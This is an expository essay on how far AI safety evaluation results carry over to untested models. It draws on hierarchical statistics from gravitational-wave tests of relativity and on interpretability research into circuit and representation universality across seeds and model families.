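Pacilio and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing events at random from the catalogue, with repeats allowed, to make new catalogues of the same size. The collaborations did this 1,000 times, which gave the 98.7% quantile a range of about 86% to 100%. They conclude that there is no evidence for physics beyond general relativity.

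They also note that the choice of events may bias the result. A vibration that lasts longer produces a stronger ringdown signal, so events with a positive deviation are more likely to meet the test's minimum strength, and the analysis does not correct for this. The result also depends on assumptions about the black holes. When the collaborations reweighted the events with a more realistic distribution of masses and spins, the hierarchical quantile for all four numbers fell from 92.5% to 67.8%. *Fortifying gravitational-wave tests of general relativity against astrophysical assumptions* (2023) recommends estimating that distribution and the deviations together.

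A single unusual event can also create an apparent spread. In *Multidimensional hierarchical tests of general relativity with gravitational waves*, Zhong, Isi and colleagues (2024) compared the final black hole's mass and spin as inferred from the early and late parts of each signal. General relativity was consistent only at the 92% level with the event GW190814 included, and at the 60% level without it. GW190814 left a black hole with a spin of about 0.28, while most in the catalogue have a spin of about 0.75. When the team included the spins in the analysis, the event made much less difference.

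### A limit for the eleventh model

The mean of a population and the value for its next member have different uncertainties. In the ringdown test, the 90% interval for the mean deviation runs from 0.03 to 0.16. The interval for an individual event's deviation runs from −0.01 to 0.22, because it also includes the estimated spread between events. This wider interval applies to a merger that nobody has observed yet. Its counterpart for AI is the range of values to expect from an untested model.

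Researchers already use hierarchical models to study AI systems, although for other purposes. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) analyses 72 separately trained language models and gives each its own offset, drawn from a Gaussian whose spread the analysis estimates. This prevents many answers from one model from counting as answers from many models. *DEPART* (2026) estimates how much of the variation in test scores between languages comes from the language itself and how much from its interaction with particular models and benchmarks.

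To set a limit for an untested model, suppose that ten models have taken a test on which 0 means ideal behaviour and higher scores mean larger deviations. All the numbers in this example are invented. The mean score is 2.0, and each score has a negligible measurement error. If the population of models is Gaussian, the one-sided 95% limit for another model from it is

mean + t × spread × √(1 + 1/n),

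where n is the number of models tested. The factor t comes from Student's t distribution and allows for the error in estimating the spread from a small sample. For ten models it is 1.83. The term under the square root allows for the error in the mean.

With a between-model spread of 0.5, the limit for the eleventh model is 2.0 + 1.83 × 0.5 × 1.05, or about 3.0. With a spread of 2.0 it is about 5.8. The average result is the same in both cases, but the second limit allows a deviation nearly twice as large.

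| Models tested | Limit for the next model, spread 0.5 | Limit for the next model, spread 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 30 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | 2.8 | 5.3 |

Testing more models helps at first by improving the estimates of the mean and the spread. But the limit never falls below the mean plus 1.64 times the spread, because the models themselves differ by that much. More tests would keep tightening the limit only if the spread were zero.

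An analyst who wrongly assumed a spread of zero would get a far tighter limit. If each score has a measurement error of 0.1, the error in the average of ten scores is about 0.03, which gives an upper limit of 2.05 on the supposed shared value. If the true spread is 2.0, almost half of all models exceed that limit. Running a hundred times as many prompts would reduce the measurement error to 0.01 and tighten the wrong limit further, but the correct limit for the eleventh model would stay at about 5.8.

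The between-model spread also determines d, the allowance for the difference between a tested model A and an untested model B. If the values for both models come from the same Gaussian population, their difference has a standard deviation of √2 times the spread, so there is a 95% probability that B's value exceeds A's by no more than 2.33 times the spread. That makes d about 1.2 for a spread of 0.5 and 4.7 for a spread of 2.0.

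Failure rates need a different scale, because a Gaussian fitted to rates near zero would include negative rates. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten models have a typical failure rate of 0.1% and a spread of 1 in log-odds. The limit for an eleventh model is then about 0.7%.

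### How many models must pass

A developer may know only whether each model passed a test. The no-failure calculation for one model still applies, with models in place of prompts. If ten models all pass and q is the share of the population of models that would fail, setting (1 − q)¹⁰ equal to 0.05 gives q = 0.26. At 95% confidence, up to 26% of the population could still fail.

| Models tested, all passing | Share of the population that could still fail (95% confidence) |
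|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

More prompts per model make each verdict more reliable but do not change these figures, because ten models are still only ten draws from the population. The 72 models in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* cover 24 training conditions with three seeds each. They would be enough to bring the share below 5% if they all came from one population, but three passes are weak evidence about any one condition.

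### When the next model is not a random draw

These limits hold only if the tested models are a fair sample of the population that the next model will come from. Physicists have a reason to expect something similar for black-hole mergers. *Neural Post-Einsteinian Test of General Relativity with the Third Gravitational-Wave Transient Catalog* (2025) assumes that one theory, with one set of constants, lies behind all the signals. Under that assumption, the theory and the astrophysics of black holes determine the distribution of the deviations.

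For AI models, the assumption is safest when a developer repeats one training recipe with new random seeds. The ten most recent models on the market are much less like a random sample, because several may come from the same developer or share training data. They would then count as fewer than ten independent models.

Selection can also distort the sample. The effect can be small for gravitational waves. *The impact of selection biases on tests of general relativity* (2023) reanalysed 12 events and found that correcting for which signals the detectors can pick up widened the estimated population only slightly. The effect could be much larger for AI if developers withhold models that do badly. If they released only models scoring below 4 from the invented population with a mean of 2.0 and a spread of 2.0, the released models would have a mean of about 1.4 and a spread of 1.6. Ten of them would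 typically give a limit of 4.5 for the next model, whereas the limit for an unscreened model should be 5.8.

Zhong and colleagues warn that the shape of the predicted range for an individual event also depends on the analyst's choice of a Gaussian distribution. Suppose that one AI model in ten has a serious defect and scores 20, while the others score around 2. A sample of ten models will contain no defective ones 35% of the time. In that case, the analyst would estimate a small spread and set a limit near 3, which at least a tenth of all models would exceed.

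Using the highest of the ten scores as the limit avoids having to choose a shape. If all eleven models come from the same population, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the eleventh has a 1/11 (9%) chance of exceeding the other ten. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 tested models. Neither percentage is guaranteed if the new model comes from a different population.

*Possible Causes of False General Relativity Violations in Gravitational Wave Observations* (2024) cites studies in which wrong assumptions about how deviations vary led to the wrong conclusion. It also reports that, in the most pessimistic case, small biases in individual events can add up to a false deviation from general relativity with as few as about 30 strong signals. A grading program that overlooks the same kind of harmful reply in every AI model would cause a comparable error, and testing more models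 would make the wrong average look more certain.

A newly designed frontier model is the hardest case, because its developer has usually changed the size, the data or the training method to make it behave differently from earlier models. Suppose the ten scores had risen steadily from 1.1 to 2.9 in order of release. Their mean is 2.0 and their spread 0.6, so the formula gives a limit of 3.2. But if the trend continues, the eleventh model will score 3.1 and the twelfth 3.3, which is above the limit. An analyst can include a trend in the hierarchical model, but a new training method may change the score by an amount unrelated to the trend, and the analyst can't estimate how large that change could be from the ten earlier scores.

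## The same circuits in networks trained from different random starts

A model trained by the same recipe as the tested one, but from a different random start, should be the easiest untested model to predict, because the two differ only by chance. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks have compared such models component by component, many of them to test the universality hypothesis. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated this hypothesis in *Zoom In* as the claim that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. A feature is a property of the input that part of a network responds to, such as a curved edge in a picture. A circuit is a set of components that together perform an identifiable function.

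Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four well-known image-recognition architectures, and some of the same simple features in networks trained on a different collection of photographs. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned that two features can be strongly correlated without being the same. For example, a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would respond to many of the same pictures.

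They described three possibilities. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could draw up a "periodic table" of features that applies to every model. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year. If it is partly true, some lessons would transfer, and researchers would have to relearn others for each model.

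### Adding on a clock face

To find out whether networks trained from different random starts learn the same circuits, researchers need tasks simple enough that they can work out a network's whole method. A popular choice is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use a modulus of 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, adds numbers with a modulus of 113. The network places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles.

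On a 12-hour clock each hour takes up 30°. The network stores 10 as the cosine and sine of 300°, which are (0.50, −0.87), and 3 as the cosine and sine of 90°, which are (0, 1). It then combines them with two identities from trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The result is (0.87, 0.50), the point at 30°, which is 1 o'clock. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point, then chooses the answer with the highest score. The correct answer scores 1.00, but its neighbours, 0 and 2, score 0.87, so a small error could change the choice.

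Using several circles makes the method more reliable. Suppose a second circle multiplies every angle by 5, so that each hour takes up 150°. The correct answer still scores 1.00 on this circle, but 0 and 2 now score −0.87.

| Possible answer to 10 + 3 | Score, 30° circle | Score, 150° circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
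| 6 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |

With both circles, the lead over the next-best answer grows from 0.13 to 1.00. Each circle's multiplier (here 1 or 5) is called its frequency. A modulus of 113 allows 56 frequencies, and many different small sets of them work.

### What fifty seeds had in common

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended this method to a family of tasks based on mathematical groups. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the turns of a clock hand or the 120 ways of reordering five objects. The network receives two operations from a group, a and b, and has to name the single operation that has the same effect as both together.

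Mathematicians can assign a matrix, a square table of numbers, to each operation in such a way that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two operations. Such an assignment, ρ, is a representation of the group. In the algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues proposed, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix of every possible answer c:

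score of c = sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹

If c is correct, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible diagonal sum. For a clock hand, the matrices are rotations and the score is twice the cosine in the worked example. Every finite group has finitely many basic representations, which correspond to the frequencies, and a network can use any set of them that distinguishes the answers.

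The team trained two architectures on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and found signs of this algorithm in all 56 networks. They looked more closely at one network trained on reorderings of five objects. Two representations accounted for 85% of the variation in its output scores. When the team deleted the more important of the two from the network's middle layer, its prediction error rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

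They then trained 50 networks on the same group, changing only the random seed, and the networks learned different sets of representations. Most learned two, but some learned more. The most common were the "sign" representation, which records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the "standard" one, which uses 4-by-4 matrices. None of the 50 learned the representation with the largest matrices. The networks consistently learned the sign representation first, but did not always learn the others in order of size. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that universality holds in a weak form, in which all models follow the same principles but fill in the details somewhat arbitrarily. They reject the strong form, in which the same features and circuits arise in every model.

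One could therefore predict which family of algorithm a network trained from a new seed would use, with an error rate. If the 56 networks were a random sample from one population, up to about 5% of that population could still use some other method, at 95% confidence. One could not assume that deleting a given representation would have the same effect in a new network. Deleting the standard representation destroyed the ability to do the task in the network that the team examined, but it should change almost nothing in a network that never learned that representation.

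### When do two networks use the same algorithm?

These counts assume that researchers can recognise the algorithm a network uses, and researchers have disagreed about this. Stander and colleagues analysed networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and concluded that the networks used a different method, based on sorting the operations into subsets called cosets.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported two methods for modular addition alone. The angle-adding method, called the Clock, requires the network to multiply numbers, which adjustable attention makes possible. Networks with fixed attention seemed to use the other method, the Pizza, which starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle.

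On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies on a line through the centre at 15°. Every pair that adds up to 1 o'clock, such as 0 and 1, has its midpoint on this line. Each possible answer has its own line, and the lines divide the disc into slices. The Pizza is weak when the midpoint falls near the centre, where all the lines cross. The score for 10 + 3 is only 0.26 times its Clock value, compared with 0.97 times for 0 + 1. The score is zero for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7.

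Both kinds of network answered every test question correctly, because several circles together make up for the weakness of each. When the researchers removed all but three circles, a Clock network still got everything right, but a Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. Someone who applied the Clock network's result to the Pizza network would have expected no errors.

Zhong and colleagues found that as they made more of the attention adjustable, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed more adjustable attention before they switched. But many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

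Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different methods. They grouped the neurons that share a frequency and studied each group as a whole. They found the disc of midpoints in the first layer of both kinds of network, including trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples. They also recorded which pair of inputs most activated each neuron in hundreds of networks. The distributions of these pairs differed by 0.02 between supposed Clocks and Pizzas, and by 0.10 between Pizzas and a simpler design without attention, on a measure where zero means identical. A fourth design, which receives the two numbers side by side, produced a doughnut-shaped surface instead of a disc. The disc is a flattened version of that surface, so the team counts both as one family of shapes.

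*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template that covers the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. A network's circles narrow down the answer in a similar but less exact way. In the clock example, the 30° circle gives high scores to 0, 1 and 2, and the 150° circle gives high scores to 1, 6 and 8, so only 1 scores high on both.

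They also derived how many frequencies a network needs. Let n be the modulus and m the number of frequencies, chosen at random. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

With ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59, and nine for a modulus a hundred times larger. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. These networks are universal in the sense that they share a formula, which would let a researcher predict roughly how many frequencies a new network will use, though not which ones. The formula holds only for some designs. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable table of inputs used about n/2 frequencies for a modulus of n, so they would need a hundred times as many for a modulus a hundred times larger.

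The disagreement over the Clock and the Pizza is partly about how much detail to ignore. A more general template fits more networks but specifies less about each one. For example, two networks can both follow McCracken and colleagues' template and still lose different amounts of accuracy when someone removes the same number of circles from each.

### Attention to the previous word in 36 language models

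Language models are too complicated for researchers to work out every step of their computation, so researchers have to compare them based on a partial understanding. Trott suggests five ways, or axes, in which circuits in two models can correspond.

| Axis | What the two circuits share |
|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
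| Positional | They are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other components in similar ways |
| Configurational | They occupy corresponding regions in the space of parameters or activity |

Trott considers only the functional axis strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. The other four axes help describe how alike the circuits are, and two circuits can match on some of them and differ on others.

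Trott studied heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. The study covered four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds each. Trott gave each model ten English stories at 16 checkpoints and calculated how much of each head's attention went to the preceding token on average. Trott then used the head with the highest average to represent the model at that checkpoint.

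In all four model sizes, this attention rose sharply at about step 1,000 of 143,000, when the models had read roughly 2 billion of their 300 billion tokens. The curves of attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The rise began slightly earlier and was steeper in larger models.

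The time of onset is the best candidate here for a number that carries over. A curve fitted to all 36 models puts it between 512 and 2,000 steps, which is within a factor of about two of step 1,000. If a tenth seed of one size comes from the same population as the other nine, there is an 80% chance that its onset will fall within their range. This guarantee is fairly weak because there are only nine seeds, and it assumes the same training recipe. A developer who doubled the amount of text per step would need to know whether onset depends on the number of steps or the total amount of text. Results from these models cannot show which, because they all used the same amount of text per step.

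The strength of the attention does not carry over so easily. A correlation compares the shapes of two curves and ignores their heights. Two heads whose attention peaks at 0.45 and 0.9 could have a correlation of 1.00, so the high correlations put no limit on the difference in strength. The peak also rises with model size, so to carry the strength over, a researcher would need a formula for that rise and a measure of how far individual models deviate from it.

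The head's location carries over worst. In the smallest models, the strongest head was in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and its depth was largely inconsistent across model sizes. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so an engineer who found the head in one seed and disabled the head with the same number in another would probably disable the wrong one. Trott measured only where the heads direct their attention, not how they affect the model's predictions.

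Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, examined the harder job of telling apart the meanings of a word such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distances between a model's representations of the word matched human judgements of how related the meanings are. Performance again jumped early, at around steps 1,000 and 2,000, but its final level varied greatly with model size. The 14-million-parameter model accounted for 15% of the variation in the human judgements, and the best model, with 6.9 billion parameters, accounted for 60%. In the small model, most of the heads involved stopped attending reliably to the clue, such as "marinated", when the researchers changed its position or part of speech, whereas several heads in a 410-million-parameter model coped with such changes. A failure rate measured on the small model's heads would therefore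 be a poor guide to the larger model's, even though both sets of heads seem to do the same job.

Some evidence suggests that larger models become more alike as they train. In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that differed only in their seed, the order of their data or the part of the data they read. The versions gave different output probabilities, but these grew more similar during training. The comparison covers only outputs, so it leaves open whether the circuits behind them also became more alike.

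### Features that match only after a rotation

At each token, a 70-million-parameter Pythia model holds its intermediate results as a list of 512 numbers, and a feature usually corresponds to a direction in this 512-dimensional space. This complicates the configurational axis, because two networks may have the same feature but store it in different directions. In a two-dimensional space, for example, one network might represent praise by raising the first number. A second network could perform the same computation with every direction rotated by 90°, so that praise raises the second number. A monitor that reads only the first number would detect praise in the first network but miss it in the second.

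McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine seeds of that Pythia model. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into features, on one seed and applied it unchanged to the others. In the deeper layers, it reconstructed their activity less accurately than always guessing the average would have. McCann then used a single batch of text to calculate the rotation that best aligned each pair of networks. With this correction, the autoencoder accounted for 85% to 99% of the variation. The rotations were indistinguishable from random ones, so a feature's direction in one seed doesn't help predict its direction in another.

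The high scores after rotation are weaker evidence of shared features than they appear. In a smaller network that McCann studied, the tool also accounted for 94% to 98% of the variation in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activity. In Mayo's terms, the test is not severe, because networks with different features could pass it if their activity had similar overall statistics.

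McCann also ran a more demanding check of whether a feature is active on the same text in both networks. Before rotation, the average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08, depending on the layer. Afterwards it was between 0.25 and 0.44, and between 15% and 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation therefore explains a good part of the difference between seeds, but many features still behave differently after correcting for it.

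The strength of an effect again fails to carry over. McCann took directions for sentiment, names and the size of numbers from one seed and added them to the activity of others, which is known as steering. The outputs of the other seeds changed between 1.8 and 10 times as much as those of the original. An upper limit on steering's side effects, measured on the original seed, could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten for another. Even checkpoints from one training run can need a correction. The tool failed without a rotation when applied to the same model at steps 3,000 and 143,000, but with a rotation it accounted for 73% of the variation.

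The rotation could still help someone adapt a monitor from one model to another. But calculating it requires activity from the second model, so it can't be used for a model that nobody can run yet. The adapted monitor would also need a new test of its error rate.

### Different circuits inside one model

A circuit may also fail to carry over from one version of a task to another within the same model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied four tasks in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They wrote several variants of each task, for example with active or passive sentences, or with two or three people in the story. For each variant, they scored the connections inside the model by their contribution to the answer and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They then replaced all other activity with activity from a different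 prompt and scored the circuit by the fraction of the model's preference for the correct answer that survived.

A circuit counted as transferring if it did as well on another variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for noise. Circuits transferred in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants.

| Task | Both directions | One direction | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
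| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The total depends heavily on the task with the boxes, which supplied 101 of the pairs. One of its large failures was in Qwen2.5-7B, where a circuit found with questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A score measured on one variant can therefore be far too high for another, even with identical parameters. Transfer in only one direction does not prove that the variants use two separate mechanisms, however, because one circuit may contain the other.

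Two circuits can also look different while doing the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for copying sequences from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but they worked across word frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits alone achieved at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Repeating the extraction with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the team trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the method told the two mechanisms apart.

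So low overlap between circuits from two seeds is poor evidence that the two networks work differently. This objection applies less to Rai and colleagues, who also tested whether the circuits still worked. The two studies also agree on copying, the one task on which all of Rai and colleagues' circuits transferred.

The choice of method adds further variation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares two ways of finding circuits for the same task in the same model. The circuits had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. Circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. As with black-hole mergers, the measured spread combines real differences with measurement error, so researchers who extract one circuit from each of two models cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the models. They would have to repeat the extraction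 on each model, ideally with more than one method, and subtract the resulting variation.

### Does anyone need a theory of what carries over?

Trott considers the objection that interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, is about individual models, so its findings need not generalise. Trott agrees that generalisation would not matter if that were the aim, but points out that many researchers in the field explicitly look for universal circuits, and that their work would be much more practical if such circuits existed. Trott quotes the periodic table passage from *Zoom In*, which describes the alternative to universal circuits as studying a few models and hoping they stop changing.

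Another objection is that automated tools will soon find the circuits in every new model, so nobody will need to predict them. Trott thinks a theory would still be useful because it would specify what makes two models alike, which researchers want to know anyway, and give them terms for describing the many results these tools produce.

Trott's reply to the point about automation is a good defence of the theory as science, but it does not show that anyone needs the theory to set a bound on an existing model. If tools could measure the relevant property directly, that measurement would be better than a prediction from related models, but the tools would first have to agree with one another more closely than the two methods in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* do. The tools also can't be used on a model that hasn't been trained yet, so a developer who wants to know in advance how it will behave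 has only predictions from earlier models.

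## Similar internal representations in different models

Comparing circuits one at a time is slow and requires researchers to work out what each circuit does, but they can also compare whole representations. A model's representation of an input is the list of numbers that one of its layers produces for it, which can be treated as a point in space. Researchers can give two models the same inputs and check whether inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the lists may have different lengths and the same position may stand for different things. Rotating all the points leaves the distances between them unchanged, so comparing distances avoids the problem of rotated features that McCann found between seeds.

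### Counting shared neighbours

A popular measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, one lists its k nearest neighbours in model A and its k nearest neighbours in model B, and counts how many appear in both lists. The score for n inputs is

overlap = average over all inputs of (number of shared neighbours) / k.

A score of 1 means every input has the same neighbours in both models. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average.

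For example, suppose two models place five pictures along a line. (Real models use hundreds or thousands of dimensions.)

| Picture | Position in A | Position in B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 2 | Dog | Horse |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | Cat | Cat |
| Horse | 3 | 3 | Dog | Cat |
| Car | 8 | 10 | Bus | Bus |
| Bus | 10 | 7 | Car | Car |

With k = 1, the models agree on the nearest neighbour of the dog, the car and the bus, so the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6, compared with 0.25 by chance. With k = 2, every picture has the same two neighbours in both models, so the overlap is 1, compared with 0.5 by chance. The same pair of models can therefore look fairly similar or identical, depending on k. Neither score takes account of the distances themselves, so it makes no difference that the cat is twice as far from the bus in model A as in model B.

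### The case for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this measure to argue that AI models are converging. They hypothesize that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond to the images and texts that models learn from.

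Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks represented images in similar ways, while weak models varied more. To compare vision models with language models, they gave Wikipedia pictures to the former and the matching captions to the latter, then measured what fraction of each item's 10 nearest neighbours the two models shared. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models. The overlap reached only 0.16, which is far above the 0.01 expected by chance with 1,024 pairs but far below 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

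One of their explanations is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves a model with fewer options. They also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. A model that learns to tell which observations tend to occur together ends up with a similarity between observations a and b that equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))].

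If two events occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 8, whether the model learned about them from pictures or from text. But the proof requires every picture and every caption to correspond to exactly one event. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data don't meet this condition, since no picture conveys a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech".

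In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) looked for dimensions that vision networks share. They scored each dimension of a network's activity by how well a linear formula could predict it from other networks' activity. In 20 networks that differed only in their random start, the scores of the 36,596 dimensions ranged from 0 to 1. Most were near 0, but a small subset of dimensions appeared in all the networks. The pattern was much the same across 19 architectures and across nine training tasks. Untrained networks also shared some dimensions, because natural images produce regular patterns even in random filters. A high score alone therefore does not prove that networks learned the same thing. But the dimensions shared by trained networks matched human brain activity much better than those shared by untrained networks.

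Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, reduced each of 162 vision models to 50 dimensions, based on the similarities between its representations of 22,248 photographs of objects. The dimensions' universality, meaning how closely they matched dimensions in other models, ranged from almost zero to 0.54, while repeated analyses of a single model typically agreed at 0.84. People shown the highest-scoring pictures for each dimension failed to interpret 78% of the least universal dimensions, but only 4% of the most universal ones, which often stood for concepts such as animals or food.

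This is good evidence that vision models have something in common, but much of each model's representation is specific to that model. Mahner and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.01) between how universal a dimension was and how much it contributed to its model's overall pattern of similarities. The universal dimensions alone would therefore leave out a large part of the model, and a failure could depend on that part.

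### What inflated the scores

Maria Brbić's group at the Swiss university EPFL found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Brbić recalls in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026) that the group began by asking why two random, untrained models should get a similarity score above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes, both of which raise the scores of larger models.

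One is width, the number of dimensions in a layer. It affects global measures such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the complete tables of similarities between inputs. For two unrelated models, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA as

√(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1),

where D_A and D_B are the effective numbers of dimensions that the two models use. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models that each use 100 dimensions would score about 0.10, and two that each use 300 would score about 0.29. The chance level of neighbour overlap with k = 10 is 0.01 in both cases, because it does not depend on width.

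The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The deeper models are therefore more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that each picture is paired with a random caption, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles they find the threshold τ that chance scores exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

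(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the score is below τ. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.30 with a τ of 0.10, and a large pair scores 0.40 with a τ of 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.14, so the large pair goes from looking more similar to looking less similar.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models became more similar in which inputs they placed near each other, but not in the distances between those inputs. The team therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on these neighbour relations.

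### How fine is the agreement?

Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a red sports car may be a lorry because the set contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model's 10 nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1% of the set instead. The two kinds of model seem to agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. Koepke and colleagues also found that, among the newest language models, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer go with a closer match to vision models.

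Agreement is much stronger between models that take the same kind of input, the more relevant case for a developer with a new language model. Such pairs kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger sets. The distances between captions within a category also had nearly the same rank order in six language models from different families, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. For Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, Shi and colleagues found that the overlap hardly changed as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 inputs.

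Researchers still disagree about whether models share larger-scale structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compares minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. More capable models shared more links even after calibration, and the paper presents this as evidence of global convergence. The agreement was much weaker when the shared links also had to have similar lengths. Shi and colleagues reply that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the result for neighbours.

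Shi and colleagues also question whether Gröger and colleagues' correction was fair to CKA. In one family of language models, calibrating the best match over all layers changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they chose the layers in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Evidence that different models represent inputs at similar distances from each other is the weakest, yet transferring a safety bound would depend most on this similarity. Whether a model refuses a request can depend on how far the request lies from some boundary in the model's representation space. Two models can have the same neighbours for every request and still place the same request at different distances from that boundary.

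### Features that depend on the autoencoder's seed

Sparse autoencoders allow a more detailed comparison. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of feature directions and expresses a layer's activity as a sum of a few of them. Its training also starts from random parameters, set by a seed separate from the model's.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They matched the features of each pair one to one, and counted a match as shared if the two features' directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on a small Pythia model, shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When they trained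 nine autoencoders on the Pythia model with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

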